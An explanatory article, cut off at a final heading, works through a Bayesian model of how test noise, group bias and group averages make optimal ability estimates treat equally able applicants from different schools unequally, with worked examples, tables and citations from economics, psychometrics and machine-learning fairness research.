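# How a Bayes-optimal use of a biased test score can treat equally able candidates from different groups unequally

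## What do bias, noise and a best estimate of ability mean here?

Colleges, employers and licensing boards often use a test score to choose among applicants. The score is an imperfect measure of something nobody can observe directly, such as how well an applicant would do in the course or the job. Luck raises or lowers it on the day, and on some tests the members of one group score lower than equally able members of another. A careful selector can allow for both problems by using the score and whatever else they know to make the most accurate possible estimate of each applicant's ability. That estimate may still differ for two equally able applicants from different groups.

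Economists have studied this since the early 1970s as statistical discrimination, the unequal treatment that can arise when employers with imperfect information use a worker's group as a clue. Psychologists who study tests discuss it as test bias and fair selection. Computer scientists took it up later, when programs trained on past data began to screen job applicants. Much of the work in all three fields uses the same small model.

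### One exam, two schools

A college has applicants from two schools, A and B, and ranks them by one exam. The schools could be any two pools of applicants. If we say the applicants from A are more able on average, we are assuming this only for these two pools in this year, and we are assuming nothing about the cause.

Ability, written θ, is the quality the college cares about. The average ability among a school's applicants is the group mean, μ. Individual abilities scatter around it in the bell shape of a normal distribution, with variance σ². (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean; its square root, the standard deviation, gives a typical distance.) The college never sees θ. It sees the score, X, which differs from ability in two ways. Noise is the chance part: a good night's sleep, a headache, a question on the one chapter the applicant skipped. It averages zero and has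 variance τ². Bias, written b, is a fixed number of points that the exam adds to or takes from everyone in a group, whatever their ability. For an applicant from school g, where g is A or B:

- θ follows a normal distribution with mean μ_g and variance σ²
- X = θ + b_g + noise, where the noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ²

One more quantity follows from these. Reliability, r, is the share of the variance in scores within a group that comes from ability:

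r = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

In an invented example, ability has a mean of 60 at school A and 50 at school B, with a standard deviation of 10 at each, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. Then r = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8, so four fifths of the variance in scores within a school comes from ability and one fifth from noise.

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set out nearly the same model for employers who pay workers according to a test. They left b out of their equations, arguing in a footnote that a constant deduction from one group's scores is harmless because a simple adjustment restores the comparison. This is true only if the selector knows the size of the deduction.

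### Why more testing removes noise and leaves bias

Suppose the exam lowers the score of everyone at school B by 5 points, and an applicant from B with an ability of 60 takes twenty different versions of it. Her average score will be close to 55, because averaging cancels most of the noise from her good and bad days but doesn't reduce the 5-point bias.

The same holds for human judges. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models evaluators whose errors combine a persistent bias with noise that varies randomly between judgments. In one calculation, twelve judges have had such similar training that their biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their verdicts cuts the noise to 0.29 of a single judge's, but reduces the bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 judges with independent biases would. The panel is therefore far more consistent than one judge but almost as biased.

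Reliability does not reveal the problem either. Taking 5 points from everybody at school B lowers their scores equally and leaves the spread unchanged, so r stays at 0.8 whether b is 0, −5 or −20. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, make the general point that bias can damage a test's validity (how well its scores support the use people make of them) without affecting its reliability. A reported reliability of 0.95 therefore doesn't show whether the test works the same way for A and B.

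The term "true score" can mislead here. As Lee and Harris explain, classical test theory, the oldest mathematical account of testing, defines a person's true score as the average of the scores they would get over many repetitions of the test. For the applicant from B, that average is 55, though her ability, θ, is 60, because her true score includes the bias.

Whether an error counts as noise or bias depends partly on what would vary if the test were repeated. A harsh examiner's marking is noise if the college assigns examiners at random, since a candidate could get a different examiner next time, but it is bias if that examiner marks every paper from school B.

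The model makes three simplifications. It gives both schools the same noise, whereas *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) studies a selector who does not know that their estimates are noisier for one group than for the other. It also makes the bias equal at every level of ability. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, use a more general version in which an extra point of ability can also raise the score more in one group than in another. Finally, the model assumes a straight-line relation between ability and score, which can only be approximate because real exam scores have a floor and a ceiling. Borsboom and his co-authors expect the approximation to be decent when a test has a reasonable number of questions of well-spread difficulty.

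### Three things people call bias

Here, b refers only to bias in the sense that equally able people from different groups get different scores. In public argument, "the test is biased" can also mean that one group scores lower on average, or that the same score goes with different later performance in different groups.

The table shows that an average gap can easily differ from a bias. School A has an unbiased exam and a mean ability of 60 throughout, while school B's values vary.

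| Mean ability at B | Bias at B | Average score at A | Average score at B | Expected score at ability 60, from A | Expected score at ability 60, from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 | −10 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 55 | −5 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| 50 | +10 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 70 |

In the top row, the schools' average scores differ by 10 points and the exam has no bias, so an applicant with an ability of 60 can expect a score of 60 from either school. The next two rows have the same average scores, but bias produces all of the gap in one and half of it in the other. In the bottom row, the average scores are equal and the exam favours B by 10 points. A college that looks only at average scores sees μ + b for each school, and no amount of such data can separate μ from b.

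The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), a professional body for testing specialists, addressed this confusion after critics asked the University of California to stop using admissions tests. NCME's *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019) compares blaming a test for score gaps to blaming a thermometer for global warming. It quotes the statement in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the profession's joint rulebook, that group differences "do not in themselves indicate that a testing application is biased or unfair". The same passage also calls for heightened scrutiny wherever such differences appear, and the table supports both points. The thermometer comparison goes further because it assumes that the instrument is accurate, and a gap in averages cannot show whether it is.

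The bias b usually comes from the questions. *Testing Bias* (Newsom, 2025) gives the example of the word "regatta", which students from richer families are more likely to know. If the exam is meant to measure reasoning, a question that depends on knowing that word lowers some applicants' scores for a reason unrelated to their reasoning. Psychologists call it measurement invariance when people of equal ability have the same distribution of scores in every group.

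The predictive meaning of bias concerns how scores relate to later performance. Suppose applicants who scored 70 average 68 in their first-year exams if they came from A and 65 if they came from B. The college would be wrong to expect the same of both. Under T. Anne Cleary's influential 1968 definition, a test is unbiased if the line that predicts later performance from the score is the same for every group, a property now known as predictive invariance. Borsboom and colleagues object that the verdict depends on which later performance the college picks and when it measures it. They add that many psychologists seem to have wrongly treated the predictive and measurement definitions as equivalent.

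From here on, "bias" means b alone.

### A lucky day, and the best estimate

If an applicant from school A scores 75 and the exam is unbiased, the college should estimate her ability at a little below 75.

The reason is easiest to see by counting applicants from a simplified school A, which has the same mean and variances but no bell curves. It sends 160 applicants: 10 with an ability of 40, 40 with 50, 60 with 60, 40 with 70 and 10 with 80. On exam day, luck adds 5 points to the scores of half the applicants at each level and takes 5 points from the other half.

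Of the 25 applicants who scored 75, 20 have an ability of 70 and had a lucky day, and 5 have an ability of 80 and had an unlucky day. Good and bad luck were equally common, but applicants with an ability of 70 far outnumber those with an ability of 80, so most of the people who scored 75 had good luck. The average ability of all 25 is 72.

The prior is what the college believed before it saw the score. Here, that is the spread of abilities among school A's applicants. The posterior is what the college should believe after seeing the score. Here, that is a four in five chance that her ability is 70 and a one in five chance that it is 80. Bayes' rule is the general method for getting from the prior to the posterior. Like the counting, it weights each possible ability by how common it is and by how often it would produce her score.

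If the college has to write down a single number for her, the Bayes estimate is the average of the posterior, 72. Suppose the college writes the same number beside all 25 applicants and then learns their abilities. With 75, its average squared error would be 25. With 70, the most common ability among them, it would be 20, and with 72 it would be 16, the lowest that any single number can achieve. "Bayes-optimal" means only that the estimate has the smallest average squared error given what the selector knows, and fairness is not part of the calculation.

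The adjustment also works upwards. Among the 25 applicants who scored 45, 20 have an ability of 50 and had a bad day, and 5 have an ability of 40 and had a good one, so the best estimate is 48. Estimates move from the score towards the school's mean, and they move further when the exam is noisier. A Stanford blog post about a 2020 paper by the computer scientists Fereshte Khani and Percy Liang describes the two extremes. If the exam is perfectly precise, the best estimate is the score itself, and if it is pure noise, the best estimate for everybody is the average.

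The estimate is optimal only if the prior is correct. Aigner and Cain assume that employers know each group's average correctly, arguing that competition would punish those who got it wrong. A college that relies on an old impression of school B faces much weaker pressure to correct it. Even with a correct prior, the estimate is right only on average. The 5 unlucky applicants of ability 80 who scored 75 receive an estimate of 72, which is 8 points below their ability. The other 20 applicants with that score receive the same estimate, which is 2 points too high for them.

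### Two demands on the college

Equally able applicants from the same school therefore get different estimates through luck alone. This inequality favours no group, and Aigner and Cain regard it as inevitable. An applicant's school may also make a systematic difference, and there are two natural ways to require that it should not.

Equal treatment of equal scores requires that applicants with the same score get the same estimate, whatever their school. If an applicant from A and one from B both score 75, the college must record the same estimate for both. Anyone with access to the files can check whether it did.

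Equal treatment of equal ability requires that applicants with the same ability get the same estimate on average, or have the same chance of acceptance, whatever their school. An applicant of ability 70 from either school may be unlucky on one exam day, but over many exam days the one from B should do as well as the one from A. Nobody can check this from the files, because they don't record ability.

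Both demands have supporters. The economist Edmund Phelps, whose 1972 article started much of this literature, examined how employers treat black and white applicants with the same test score. Aigner and Cain replied that a score matters only as a sign of productivity, so economic discrimination must mean different pay for the same ability. Borsboom and colleagues likewise expect a truly fair procedure to give people of the same ability the same chance of selection, though they also have other requirements.

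Fairness involves more than either demand. *Realizing fairness through accessibility for all test takers and for specific groups* (2025) summarises the *Standards* as describing several views of fairness, including the absence of measurement bias, equitable treatment during testing, and access to what the test is supposed to measure. No formula for handling scores can address the complaint of an applicant whose exam hall had no ramp.

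With a perfect exam, treating equal scores equally would also treat equal ability equally, since score and ability would be the same number. Bias makes the two demands conflict, even without noise. Suppose the exam measures ability exactly, except that it takes 5 points from everyone at school B. A 70 from school A then means an ability of 70, and a 70 from school B means 75. A college that knows this can add the 5 points back, which treats equal ability equally but gives different estimates to equal scores. If it leaves the scores alone, it treats equal scores equally but gives different estimates to equally able candidates.

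## When does the best estimate come out the same for both groups?

A college that knows its exam lowers every score at school B by 5 points can add them back. If the exam is also noisy, the college must decide how far to trust the corrected score. The less it trusts the score, the more it relies on the average ability at the applicant's school. Two applicants who differ only in their school can then get different estimates, even if the college makes no mistakes. In the normal model, we can work out exactly when this happens with a little algebra.

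### From the score to the estimate

An applicant from school g scores x. The college knows the bias, b_g, and subtracts it, which leaves her ability plus noise. It also knows that ability at her school averages μ_g. It could use either the corrected score or the school's mean to estimate her ability. The corrected score has an average squared error of τ², the variance of the noise. The school's mean has an average squared error of σ², the variance of ability at the school.

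A weighted average of the two does better than either. Let w be the weight on the corrected score and 1 − w the weight on the school's mean. The error then has two parts: w times the noise, and 1 − w times the distance between her ability and the school's mean. Noise is independent of ability, so on average the two parts neither cancel nor reinforce each other, and the average squared error is

w²τ² + (1 − w)²σ²

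A larger w lets in more noise, while a smaller w ignores more of what makes her different from her schoolmates. The total is smallest where wτ² = (1 − w)σ², which gives w = σ²/(σ² + τ²). This is the reliability, r, so the best estimate is

m_g(x) = (1 − r)μ_g + r(x − b_g)

School A has a mean of 60, and the exam is unbiased with a reliability of 0.8. For a score of 75, the best estimate is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 75 = 72, the same as we got by counting applicants.

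This derivation compared only weighted averages, but when ability and noise are both normally distributed, no other rule has a lower average squared error. The posterior is then normal with mean m_g(x), so m_g(x) is the Bayes estimate. If the college uses another estimate, a, the average squared error rises by exactly (a − m_g(x))². With other distributions, the posterior mean may not be linear in the score, in which case the formula gives only the best linear estimate.

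### A formula from educational testing

Educational testers were using this formula at least 25 years before economists adopted it. They name it after the psychologist and statistician Truman Kelley, and *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* (Brennan, 2012) cites his 1947 textbook for it. Brennan's version has the same weights but no term for b, because it estimates the true score, which includes any bias. Testers call the result a regressed score because the formula moves each person's score towards the mean.

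People who prefer regressed scores usually point to their smaller average squared error, which in the college's notation is rτ² rather than τ². Brennan thinks they also have substantial drawbacks. One objection is that, in theory, a person has as many regressed scores as groups she belongs to. A college could move an applicant towards the mean of her school, of her town or of all the girls who sat the exam, and would get a different score each time. Regressed scores put people in the same order as raw scores if everyone is moved towards a single mean, but Brennan considers it highly unlikely that the order will stay the same if a tester moves men towards the men's mean and women towards the women's.

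Each applicant has only one best estimate, because it uses all of the selector's information at once. But that information depends on what the application form asks. If a college records applicants' schools but not their towns, the formula does not justify that choice.

Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, applied the same reasoning to hiring. He began with a traveller choosing between dinner at the hotel and dinner somewhere in a strange town. If finding out about each restaurant takes too much time or money, and the traveller believes the hotel is worse at least half the time, it is rational to always eat elsewhere, even though the hotel would sometimes have been better.

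Phelps's employer, similarly, has no dislike of black workers but believes that black applicants are less qualified on average, perhaps because of his experience with earlier employees or because he thinks they grow up disadvantaged. He predicts each applicant's qualification from both test score and skin colour. If qualification varies equally within both groups and the test is equally noisy for both, his predictions plotted against test score form two parallel lines, with the line for black applicants lower. Phelps did not mean this to excuse the employer, writing that "discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical."

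Aigner and Cain wrote the prediction as the sum of a group effect, (1 − r)μ, and an individual effect, r times the score. Phelps had compared applicants with the same test score. Aigner and Cain also compared workers of the same ability, and different conditions determine whether the two groups get the same estimate in that comparison.

### Two applicants with the same score

Write Δ for the value at school A minus the value at school B, so that Δμ is the difference in average ability and Δb is the difference in bias. If an applicant from each school scores x, the gap between their estimates is

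m_A(x) − m_B(x) = (1 − r)Δμ − rΔb

The score has dropped out, so the gap is the same for high scores and low ones.

Suppose that ability averages 52 at school A and 48 at school B, and that ability and noise both have a standard deviation of 10. This exam is much less reliable than the earlier one, with an r of 0.5, so each estimate lies halfway between the corrected score and the school's mean. If the exam has no bias, a score of 70 gives an estimate of 61 for an applicant from A and 59 for one from B. The applicant from B would need to score 74 to get an estimate of 61.

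Aigner and Cain deny that such a gap is economic discrimination. If the groups really differ in average ability, people from the group with the higher average are more able, on average, than people from the other group with the same score. In their view, an employer who paid people with the same score equally would be discriminating against the group with the higher average.

The gap is easy to overlook because it appears even when the exam is unbiased. *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) quotes a test-review guide from the European Federation of Psychologists' Associations, which states that raw scores "have the same meanings and can be compared across groups" if people with the same level of a trait have the same expected score in every group. Sočan objects that a psychologist sees a client's score but never the trait, so she needs to know whether two people with the same score have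 the same expected trait level. If they come from different groups, their expected levels differ by (1 − r)Δμ on an unbiased, equally reliable test, where r is the reliability and Δμ is the difference between the group means.

He illustrates this with a ten-question scale of psychological resilience. A model with no bias between people with more and less education fitted the data well, but the more educated group averaged about a third of a standard deviation higher. At any score below about 33 out of 40, a more educated person therefore had higher expected resilience than a less educated person with the same score. Above 33, the order reversed, because the scale was slightly less reliable for the more educated group, so their estimates moved further towards the mean.

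With equal reliability, the gap at equal scores closes only if rΔb = (1 − r)Δμ. Since (1 − r)/r equals τ²/σ², this means

Δb = (τ²/σ²)Δμ

For applicants with the same score to get the same estimate, the exam must favour the school with the higher average by just enough to cancel the effect of that average. In the example, τ²/σ² is 1, so the exam has to give applicants from A a 4-point advantage. When an applicant from A scores 70, the college subtracts 4 and takes the midpoint of 66 and A's average of 52, which is 59. For an applicant from B who scores 70, it takes the midpoint of 70 and B's average of 48, which is also 59. Compared with the estimate for B, A's higher average adds 2 points and the correction for bias subtracts 2.

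When the exam is more reliable, a smaller bias produces this balance. With r = 0.8, τ²/σ² is a quarter, so a bias of 2.5 points balances a 10-point difference in average ability.

At the balancing point, knowing the applicant's school doesn't change the college's estimate. In the example, the estimate is 24 + x/2 for everybody, and a college that didn't know about the two schools would find the same line from enough past scores and abilities. The exam still gives 4 extra points to everyone from A, which would be easy to miss because the estimate is the same for both schools.

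Arbuzov reaches the same condition from the opposite direction, by asking how much better candidates from a disfavoured group are than candidates from a favoured group with the same raw score. He relates this to the economist Gary Becker's outcome test, which treats better performance by a group's accepted candidates as evidence of bias against that group. Better performance by the disfavoured group at the same score is evidence of bias if the groups' averages are equal. When the averages differ, the performance gap reflects both the bias and the difference in averages, so Arbuzov concludes that the gap alone cannot identify a bias. In the example with the 4-point bias, applicants from both schools who scored 70 would do equally well on average, so comparing their performance would not reveal the bias.

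### Two applicants with the same ability

Now give both applicants the same ability, θ, and compare the estimates they would get on average over many exam days. An applicant from school g scores θ + b_g on average. The college subtracts b_g, and her average estimate is

(1 − r)μ_g + rθ

The gap between the schools is therefore (1 − r)Δμ. The college knows about the bias and removes it whatever its size, so no bias can close the gap. The gap is zero only if the two schools have the same average ability or the exam has no noise.

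In the example, applicants with an ability of 70 get an average estimate of 61 if they come from A and 59 if they come from B. The 4-point bias that made the estimates agree at equal scores doesn't close this gap. With that bias, applicants from A with an ability of 70 score 74 on average, which gives an average estimate of 61. Equally able applicants from B score 70 on average and still get an average estimate of 59.

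A more reliable exam reduces the gap, but a large difference between the group averages can cancel that reduction. With the earlier averages of 60 and 50 and a reliability of 0.8, the gap is (1 − 0.8) × 10 = 2 points, the same as in the present example.

Each school's estimates are correct on average, but applicants from B still get lower estimates than equally able applicants from A at every level of ability, because estimates move towards the average ability at the applicant's own school. An applicant with an ability of 50 would get an average estimate of 51 at A, where she is below average, and 49 at B, where she is above average. At an ability of 70, both schools' estimates are too low on average, and A's are closer to the truth. At 30, the estimates average 41 at A and 39 at B, so both are too high and B's are closer. Across all of a school's applicants, the overestimates and underestimates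 balance, so the average estimate matches the average ability, which is 52 at A and 48 at B.

In *A Statistical Theory of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1974), an early version of their 1977 article, Aigner and Cain listed different pay for workers of the same true ability as one possible definition of discrimination. In the 1977 version, they acknowledge that, when black workers' average ability is lower, "at every ability level a black will be paid less than his white counterpart". They call this inequality "profoundly disturbing" but still don't count it as discrimination by employers, because each group's average pay matches its average productivity. They trace the difference in averages to discrimination workers faced before entering the labour market, for example in schooling.

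This is somewhat at odds with their criticism of Phelps. They objected to his comparing workers with equal scores because, they argued, discrimination means unequal pay for equal ability. In this case, equally able workers do receive systematically different pay depending on their group, yet Aigner and Cain use group averages to conclude that the employer does not discriminate. Both comparisons are accurate, and algebra cannot be used to decide which one should determine whether the pay is discriminatory.

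Aigner and Cain argue that the gap should shrink as employers learn more about each worker. Suppose the college gives a second exam that is as noisy as the first, with independent errors. The weight on the school's average falls from a half to a third, and the gap at equal ability falls from 2 points to about 1.3.

Garg, Li and Monachou (2026), in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, extend Phelps's formula to applications with any number of parts, such as grades, letters and test scores. Less noisy parts get more weight. They find that, as with a single exam, a college that knows how far each part overstates or understates a group's ability on average can correct for this completely. As an example, they mention colleges that check how many advanced courses an applicant's school offers. The groups in their model have the same average ability, so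 the only inequality left in the estimates comes from unequal noise. Unequal access to the test is a separate source of inequality, because it keeps some students from applying.

Both gaps calculated for the college depend on the schools having the same r. If the noise or the spread of ability differs, the gap changes with the level of ability. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) allows for this by restating Phelps's model with a separate mean and variance of productivity for each group. Chambers and Echenique (2018), in *A Characterization of "Phelpsian" Statistical Discrimination*, treat differences in information as central to the theory. Their two groups have identical skills, but one earns more because employers have different information about it. Aigner and Cain doubted that groups with unequal averages would often have equally reliable scores. If two groups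 start with the same raw ability and one has had better schooling, they saw no reason to expect an equal spread of ability afterwards.

### If the college leaves the bias in or ignores the school

A college that wrongly believes its exam to be unbiased will use the school averages but subtract nothing from the scores. Its estimate is (1 − r)μ_g + rx. An applicant of ability θ still scores θ + b_g on average, so the gap between equally able applicants becomes

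(1 − r)Δμ + rΔb

This is zero only if Δb = −(τ²/σ²)Δμ. The required bias is the same size as the one that equalises estimates at equal scores, but it must work against the school with the higher average. In the example, an unnoticed bias of 4 points against A would lower A's average estimate at ability 70 from 61 to 59, the same as B's. The college would then treat equally able applicants alike because the unnoticed bias happened to offset the effect of the averages.

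Critics of a test usually worry that it is biased against the group with the lower average. Such a bias adds to the gap caused by the difference in averages. If the exam favours A by 4 points and the college doesn't notice, applicants with an ability of 70 get an average estimate of 63 in A and 59 in B, a gap twice as large as the one left by a full correction.

The bias does more damage if the college also takes the school averages from the biased exam. The college then uses μ_g + b_g as the average for each school instead of μ_g, so the bias enters through both the applicant's own score and the average. The gap at equal ability becomes (1 − r)Δμ + Δb. If the exam favours A by 4 points, the college believes that ability at A averages 56. Applicants of ability 70 then get an average estimate of 65 if they come from A and 59 if they come from B.

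The college might instead ignore schools altogether. Phelps mentions that the Boston Symphony Orchestra auditioned candidates behind an opaque screen, and that the law forbade American employers to ask about race on written applications. A college behind such a screen moves every score towards one common mean, so equal scores always get equal estimates. The common mean cancels out when the college compares applicants of equal ability, and the gap is

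rΔb

The gap between the average estimates for equally able applicants is zero only if the exam's bias is the same for both schools. With a common mean of 50 and an unbiased exam, applicants of ability 70 get an average estimate of 60 whichever school they attended. If the exam favours A by 4 points, the average estimate is 62 for applicants from A and 60 for those from the other school. The college can no longer subtract the bias because it doesn't know whose scores are biased.

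The best weight for the combined pool may differ slightly from r, because the pool has a different spread of abilities and scores from either school alone, but any weight above zero leads to the same condition. Leaving the school off the form may also not be enough to hide it. The Stanford blog post points out that real data sets usually contain many other facts from which a program can predict a person's group, and that a program trained to reduce its errors benefits from doing so.

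The table lists the four results, assuming the exam has some noise. The last three columns give the gap in points for the example.

| What the college does | Applicants compared | Gap in estimates, A minus B | Zero only if | 4 points against A | No bias | 4 points for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the school and corrects the bias | Same score | (1 − r)Δμ − rΔb | Δb = (τ²/σ²)Δμ | 4 | 2 | 0 |
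| Uses the school and corrects the bias | Same ability | (1 − r)Δμ | Δμ = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Uses the school and leaves the bias in | Same ability | (1 − r)Δμ + rΔb | Δb = −(τ²/σ²)Δμ | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Ignores the school | Same ability | rΔb | Δb = 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

A fully informed college can rarely have both an unbiased exam and equal estimates for equal scores, though both are attractive. Equal estimates for equal scores require Δb = (τ²/σ²)Δμ. An unbiased exam has Δb = 0, so it meets this condition only if the schools have the same average ability or the exam has no noise. Psychologists have proved more general versions of this result.

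With a biased exam, the college can sometimes give the same estimate to applicants with equal scores, but it still doesn't do so for applicants with equal ability. If the exam is unbiased and the college ignores schools, it achieves both kinds of equality but loses some accuracy, because it doesn't use the schools' averages of 52 and 48. Its estimate is 1 point lower than the fully informed one for every applicant from A and 1 point higher for every applicant from B.

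### When nobody knows the size of the bias

These calculations assume that the college either knows the size of the bias or overlooks it. More often, a college suspects that its exam is biased but can't say by how much. Suppose its uncertainty about each school's bias follows a normal distribution centered on zero, its best guess, with a standard deviation of 5 points and so a variance, v, of 25.

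For a single applicant, this uncertainty acts as extra noise. Her score differs from her ability by luck, with a variance of 100, and by an unknown bias, with a variance of 25. One score cannot separate the two. The best weight on the score is therefore

σ²/(σ² + τ² + v) = 100/225 ≈ 0.44

This is lower than 0.5, as if the exam had become less reliable. The college now relies more on the school averages, so the gap between equally able applicants grows. Even if the exam turns out to have no bias, the gap is 0.56 × 4, or about 2.2 points instead of 2.

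The exam's bias doesn't average out across a school's applicants as luck does, because they all share it. Suppose the exam scores everyone at B 5 points too low and is accurate for A. Every estimate at B is then about 2.2 points lower than it would be without the bias. Across 400 applicants, luck typically moves the school's average estimate by only about 0.2 points, but the 2.2 points remain. Among applicants with an ability of 70, the estimates average 60.0 at A and 55.6 at B, which is twice the gap there would be without the bias. If the exam had instead scored everyone at B 5 points too high, both averages would be 60.0, and the college would be treating equal ability equally, although it would not know this.

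Arbuzov similarly points out that noise shared by all the judges on a panel would act exactly like a shared bias. More exams of the same kind don't solve the problem either. If each applicant from B took a hundred versions with the same unknown bias, the noise in her average score would almost vanish, but the best weight on that average would rise only to about 0.8 because the bias would still be unknown.

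If the college knew for certain that ability at B averages 48, it could work out the bias from B's average score. An average of 43 across several thousand applicants would show that the exam lowers their scores by 5 points, and the college could add those points back. Usually, though, the exam is also one of the college's main sources of information about B's average ability, and the average score shows only the sum of ability and bias.

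Suppose the college expected B's ability to average 48, but was as unsure of this as of the bias, with a standard deviation of 5 for each. The scores average 43. The applicants may be weaker than the college expected, or the exam may be biased against them. Because the college was equally unsure about both, its best guess splits the 5-point shortfall equally, giving an average ability of 45.5 and a bias of −2.5. If the whole shortfall was really bias, every applicant from B gets an estimate 2.5 points lower than she would from a college that knew this.

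Several thousand more scores would not change this division, because they would only confirm the average of 43. The college divides the 5 points according to what it believed before the exam. A college certain that its exam had no bias would attribute the whole difference to ability, and its estimates for applicants from B would be 5 points too low.

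## How much do the estimates change who is accepted?

In the example where ability averages 52 at school A and 48 at school B, a fully informed college's estimates for equally able applicants from the two schools differ by only 2 points on average. But the college must accept or reject each applicant, so 2 points can greatly change the chances of an applicant near the cutoff.

### One rule, two cut-offs

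Suppose the college accepts everyone whose estimate is at least c, whichever school they attended. Write t_g for the lowest corrected score (the score minus any bias) at which it accepts an applicant from school g. An applicant with that score has an estimate of exactly c, so

(1 − r)μ_g + r t_g = c

and therefore

t_g = μ_g + (c − μ_g)/r

Each estimate in this example lies halfway between the corrected score and the school's average. If c is 60, an applicant from A needs an estimate 8 points above her school's average, so her corrected score must be 16 points above it, which is 68. An applicant from B needs an estimate 12 points above hers, so her corrected score must be 24 points above it, which is 72.

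The distance between the cut-offs is

t_B − t_A = (τ²/σ²)Δμ

where Δμ is again A's average minus B's. The bar c has dropped out, so the distance is 4 points however selective the college is. If it accepted everyone with an estimate of at least 40, the cut-offs would be 28 and 32.

### From cut-offs to chances

An applicant of ability θ gets a corrected score of θ plus noise. The college accepts her if that total reaches t_g, and the chance of this is

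Φ((θ − t_g)/τ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above the mean. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84%, and Φ(−1) is about 16%.

An ability of 70 is 2 points above A's cut-off and 2 points below B's. The noise has a standard deviation of 10, so an applicant with this ability has a Φ(0.2), or 58%, chance of being accepted if they are from A and a Φ(−0.2), or 42%, chance if they are from B.

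| Ability | Chance of acceptance from A | Chance of acceptance from B |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| 65 | 38.2% | 24.2% |
| 70 | 57.9% | 42.1% |
| 75 | 75.8% | 61.8% |
| 85 | 95.5% | 90.3% |

The gap is largest, at about 16 percentage points, for applicants whose ability is midway between the two cut-offs. An applicant with an ability of 70 would score between 68 and 72 on about 16% of exam days, which is enough for someone from A but too low for someone from B. The cut-offs are 4 points apart because each extra point of score raises the estimate by only half a point, so an applicant from B needs 4 more points of score to make up a 2-point difference in the estimate.

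A more reliable exam would narrow the gap between equally able candidates. If the noise had a standard deviation of 5, reliability would be 0.8, the cut-offs would be 62 and 63, and the largest gap in chances of acceptance would be about 8 percentage points.

### Who gets in

The college accepts about 12.9% of the applicants from A and 4.5% of those from B, although 21.2% of applicants from A and 11.5% from B have an ability above 60. Estimates are less spread out than abilities, so fewer of them exceed 60. The shortfall is proportionally larger for B, where 60 is further above the average. Among applicants whose ability is above 60, the college accepts about 41% from A and 25% from B.

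Greater selectivity makes the imbalance worse. A's acceptance rate is nearly three times B's when c is 60 and almost six times B's when c is 70. Yet the share of applicants with an ability above 70 is only about two and a half times as high in A as in B.

Someone who looked only at the accepted students might draw the opposite conclusion. Their average ability is 63.5 if they came from A and 62.9 if they came from B, so a careless version of Becker's outcome test would suggest that the college had been harder on A. Arbuzov warns that averages over everyone admitted can mislead in this way. The test should compare people right at the bar, whose expected ability is 60 for both schools. A's average is higher because more of its accepted applicants are far above the bar.

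A single cut-off on the raw score can produce all these results. Suppose the exam adds 4 points to the score of everyone at A. The college subtracts them before it forms its estimates, so the corrected cut-off of 68 for A corresponds to a raw score of 72, the same as for B. The college would then accept every applicant who scored 72 or more and reject everyone else, but an applicant of ability 70 would still have a 58% chance of being accepted from A and a 42% chance from B.

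If the college knew the true school averages but failed to notice those 4 points, it would accept applicants from A with raw scores of 68 or higher. Someone from A with an ability of 70 scores 74 on average, so her chance of being accepted would rise to 73%, while an equally able applicant from B would still have a 42% chance.

### What a program learns from perfect data

The Stanford blog post on Khani and Liang's work applies the same reasoning to hiring by machine learning. A fictitious city wants to hire everyone whose skill is above zero, but sees only a noisy, unbiased exam score. It considers hiring an unqualified person and rejecting a qualified one equally bad, so it should hire an applicant whenever she is more likely than not to be qualified. In the normal model, this means hiring her whenever her expected skill is above zero. The best cut-off on the exam is

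−μ(σ²_noise/σ²_skill)

which is the college's formula with c set to zero. If skill averages −1, and skill and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the cut-off is 1. For a second group with an average of 0, it would be 0.

The city could also let a program find the cut-off. The post describes an ideal case in which an unlimited number of people take the exam, and the city hires them all and observes their true skill. A standard regression trained on these records finds the optimal cut-off for each group, and the cut-offs differ if the groups' averages differ. Unequal cut-offs can therefore arise even with unlimited data and unprejudiced records. Real employers have neither unlimited data nor any record of how rejected applicants would have performed, so their programs can make further errors.

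The result doesn't depend on treating the two errors as equally bad. If the city considered hiring an unqualified applicant worse than rejecting a qualified one, it would require a higher probability that an applicant is qualified. If the noise and the spread of skill are the same in both groups, this raises both cut-offs by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change.

In *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, Khani and Liang (2019) proved a more general result for linear regression with any number of noisy features. They assumed that each feature is equally noisy for everyone and that the learner has infinite data and correct outcomes. If the learner knows each person's group, it still makes different predictions, on average, for people from different groups with identical underlying features. With a single feature that measures ability directly, the difference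 is (1 − r)Δμ, the same gap as in the college's estimates. A learner that doesn't know the group treats such people alike, but on average it underestimates the group with the higher mean and overestimates the other.

They then added noise to three real data sets, on crime rates in American communities, the final grades of law students and the grades of secondary-school pupils. Where the groups had different averages, more noise led the regression to put more weight on group membership. Male and female law students had similar averages, and adding noise did not create a gap between their average errors. These experiments support the proposed mechanism, but they can't show how unequally a program treats equally able people, because nobody observes the underlying features.

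Khani and Liang also studied what happens if the groups' averages become equal after training. A program that ignores group membership immediately stops over- or underestimating either group, but one that uses it keeps applying the old difference until new data outweigh the old. After K new batches, each as large as the original, the gap is about 1/(K + 1) of its former size, so nine batches would reduce it to about a tenth.

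### When one school's scores are noisier

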